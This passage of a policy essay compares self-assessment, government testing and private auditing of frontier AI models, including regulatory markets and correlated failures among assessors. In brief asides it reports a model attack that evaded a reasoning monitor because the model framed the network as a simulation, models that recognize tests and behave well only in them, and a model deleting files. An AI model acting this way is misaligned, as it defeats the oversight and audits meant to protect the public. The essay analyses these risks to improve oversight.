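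The government had meanwhile shown that it could stop a release. Soon after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, an export control directive led the company to suspend access (Domino and Weedon, 2026, *Who Is AI Risk For?*). *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) dates the restriction to June 12 and the models' return to July 1. It also notes that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and calls the result a licensing system in practice.

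The Commerce Department kept two leading models off the market for 19 days, which no private auditor could have done. Acting that quickly could save lives if a model is about to cause a disaster. But the department acted only ten days into the 60 that the June order gave agencies to set up their evaluation process, and outsiders had no published standard against which to judge the decision. A government with this power could also use it against a company that criticized officials, or spare one that had befriended them. Such favoritism would be harder to hide if officials had to announce in advance what would justify a suspension and defend each one in court.

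### Private auditors under public supervision

Brundage and colleagues want private firms and non-profits to do most audits, with public supervision through a proposed "auditor of auditors". They distrust self-assessment because it has a poor record in other industries, and they doubt that governments alone will have enough expertise, staff and agility. They also want governments to require audits of the AI systems they buy, especially for health and defense. This would give developers a commercial reason to accept audits even where the law doesn't require them.

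AISI's work weakens the claim about expertise, at least for hacking tests in Britain, but the slow hiring in the US supports the claim about staff. A private market also lets several teams try different methods, and a change of government is less likely to shut them all down at once. But private auditors need paying clients or donors, and many of the people who wrote the proposal work for organizations that could receive the money.

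Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed going further in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the results it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators that could show how they would achieve them. Every AI company would have to hire a licensed regulator of its choice, which would write the detailed rules and supervise the company. Regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would check their results and withdraw the license of any that failed.

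Hadfield and Clark's scheme divides the work sensibly, because legislators are better at deciding which outcomes are acceptable than at specifying how to test a neural network. However, it depends on measuring those outcomes. Suppose the target were one catastrophe per 1,000 releases, and the companies under one regulator released 12 models a year. A regulator that met the target would have a catastrophe about once in 83 years. One that was ten times worse would have a catastrophe about every eight years, and the government might not discover the difference until it was too late. The scheme is better suited to frequent, visible harms, such as customer-service agents leaking personal data.

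Letting the companies choose a regulator also encourages them to look for a lenient one, and in Bova's model, rewards for catching violations could make the problem worse. The government could reduce the search for lenient regulators by assigning them itself, but that would remove much of the competition that is supposed to improve regulators.

### Who defines harm, and whom an audit protects

The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the main causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or do more to protect AI companies than the public. Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote this analysis and used to lead work on responsible AI at Meta, believes outside testing alone will not make frontier models safe, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

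Someone has to decide what counts as harm before an auditor can look for it. Domino and Weedon point out that lists of AI risks look objective but reflect human choices about what to name and measure. They think the current debate favors technical fixes over protecting people's rights and holding companies responsible. An auditor who tests only whether a chatbot helps people make biological weapons could pass one that encourages teenagers to harm themselves.

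Brundage and colleagues divide risks into four categories: misuse, unintended behavior, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI and self-harm. But a list written by experts can leave out harms that matter to people who had no say in it. Public consultation would help if the final list came from a body the public could vote out. The same problem arises in government testing, which has concentrated on security threats, and in self-assessment, where the company draws up the list alone.

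A further difficulty is that the company being audited controls the auditor's access. Aswad (2026) asks in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will create meaningful oversight. Anthropic chose METR as the evaluator, set the terms of its access, and redacted key evidence from the October assessment. METR can disclose these limits, but it cannot force Anthropic to grant it access again.

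Anthropic replies that it can't publish everything, because some details would help malicious users or reveal commercial secrets. It says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company does, and that they should hold no shares in the company. These are good reasons to let in outsiders, but they don't justify letting Anthropic choose them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to handle accreditation and funding. It argues that safety claims rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they selected, which overlooks AISI but is otherwise close to true. A clearinghouse would address the choice of auditor, but only a law or a binding contract could guarantee access.

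The strongest criticism of outside testing is that it can shift the burden of proof from the developer to the public. If testers look for danger and find none, a developer may treat that as proof of safety. The public then has to find a flaw before anyone will delay a release, even though the developer creates the risk. The calculation behind the effective deployment threshold puts the burden back on the developer, because a clean audit justifies release only if the developer can defend both its estimate of the initial risk and the auditor's detection rate.

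A company can use a weak audit to deflect blame, but without any audit it could still cite its own tests, which are usually even less independent. A better remedy than refusing all audits is to make them less useful as excuses. California, for example, dropped its plan to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. Auditors can also state what they did not examine, and customers and courts can give the company no credit for those areas.

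### Combinations that fail together

A developer, a private auditor and a government tester could all approve the same model and be wrong for the same reason if they rely on the same evidence. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, regulators in other countries had approved the plane largely because the FAA had, and the FAA had relied on Boeing's analysis for much of its evidence.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for AI developers, distinguishes two kinds of outside check. In a confirmatory assessment, outsiders examine how the developer carried out its tests and whether the results support its conclusions. In a robustness assessment, they use independent methods. A confirmatory assessment can catch bad reasoning and selective reporting, but any fault in the original data may carry over.

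In a hypothetical group of 1,000 systems, 100 have a serious flaw. In 20 of those, the developer's test records make the system look sound. Each assessor who relies on the records misses all 20 of these flaws, catches 80% of the other 80, and fails 10% of sound systems. Assessors' mistakes are otherwise independent of one another.

| Who has passed the system | Flawed systems that pass | Sound systems that pass | Risk after all have passed it |
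|---|---|---|---|
| One assessor using the records | 36 | 810 | 4.3% |
| Two assessors using the records | 23 | 729 | 3.1% |
| Three assessors using the records | 21 | 656 | 3.1% |
| Two using the records and one 50% assessor with separate evidence | 12 | 656 | 1.7% |

Adding a third assessor who uses the same records hardly changes the risk, which stays just above the 3% tolerance. Replacing that assessor with one who catches only half of flaws but gathers its own evidence lowers the risk to 1.7%. So when a developer has already tested well, an outside assessor's independence from the developer's data can matter more than its skill. In either case, 244 of the 900 sound systems would wrongly fail at least one of the three checks.

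Separate organizations can unknowingly rely on the same evidence. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. If a developer, an auditor and a government laboratory all bought their exercises from one supplier, a single mistake could affect all of their results. They could also make the same error by trusting a model's written account of its reasons. When Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' reasoning, the monitor missed the Mythos 5 attack because that reasoning led it to classify the network as a simulation. Other monitors, which can block dangerous actions as they happen, caught the attack reliably.

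When self-assessment, government testing and private auditing are combined well, each assessor has some evidence that the others did not supply. The developer can provide its logs and test results, the government can run secret tests on the final model, and the private auditor can interview staff and get computing records directly from the cloud provider. All three will still miss a model that recognizes every test and behaves well in each. Reports from victims and customers after release are useful partly because none of the assessors controls them.

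Each assessor should also write down its conclusions before seeing the others', because an auditor who knows that a respected laboratory has passed a model may stop looking for problems too soon. The assessors should then compare notes, since a strange answer from the model that one of them ignored may explain something another found.

### Which assessor for which decision

Developers are best placed to make the many small safety decisions that come up during training. An engineer who notices a model deleting files needs to stop it immediately, and no outsider can review every change to a filter. The developer should record these decisions so an auditor can later check a random sample. Self-assessment may also be enough for a low-risk product whose faults are easy to see and reverse, such as a tool that suggests titles for photographs.

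Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in testing for critical risks when the tests require sensitive information or deep access to the model, such as tests of whether it could help with a biological weapon or an attack on the power grid. Publicly appointed specialists could join the officials where the government lacks a skill. Their comparison of industries did not measure which arrangement prevented the most harm, but the case for involving public bodies directly is strong when the test depends on secret intelligence.

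Private auditors are better suited than governments to checking whether a company follows its own safety framework, protects its model's weights and describes its test results accurately. Stein and colleagues would also have them run standard benchmarks, with public bodies accrediting the auditors and penalizing poor work. Much of this work resembles audits that other industries already buy, and the number of companies needing it could grow faster than a government can hire people to do it. A hospital deciding whether to buy a chatbot could use a private auditor's report, but could do little with a classified government assessment.

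A public authority, rather than the auditor, should decide whether a company may release a model despite a serious finding. An auditor can estimate the risk, but if it could also ban products, companies would put it under enormous pressure and it might start to soften its findings. The authority should follow a published standard, with a short deadline and a right of appeal. In an emergency, it could suspend a release first and explain within days, showing any classified evidence to a judge in private.

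Legislators should decide how much risk the public must bear and which harms count, because many of the people exposed to that risk will never use the product. Experts can estimate the risk for them, for example a 2% chance that a release contains a serious flaw.
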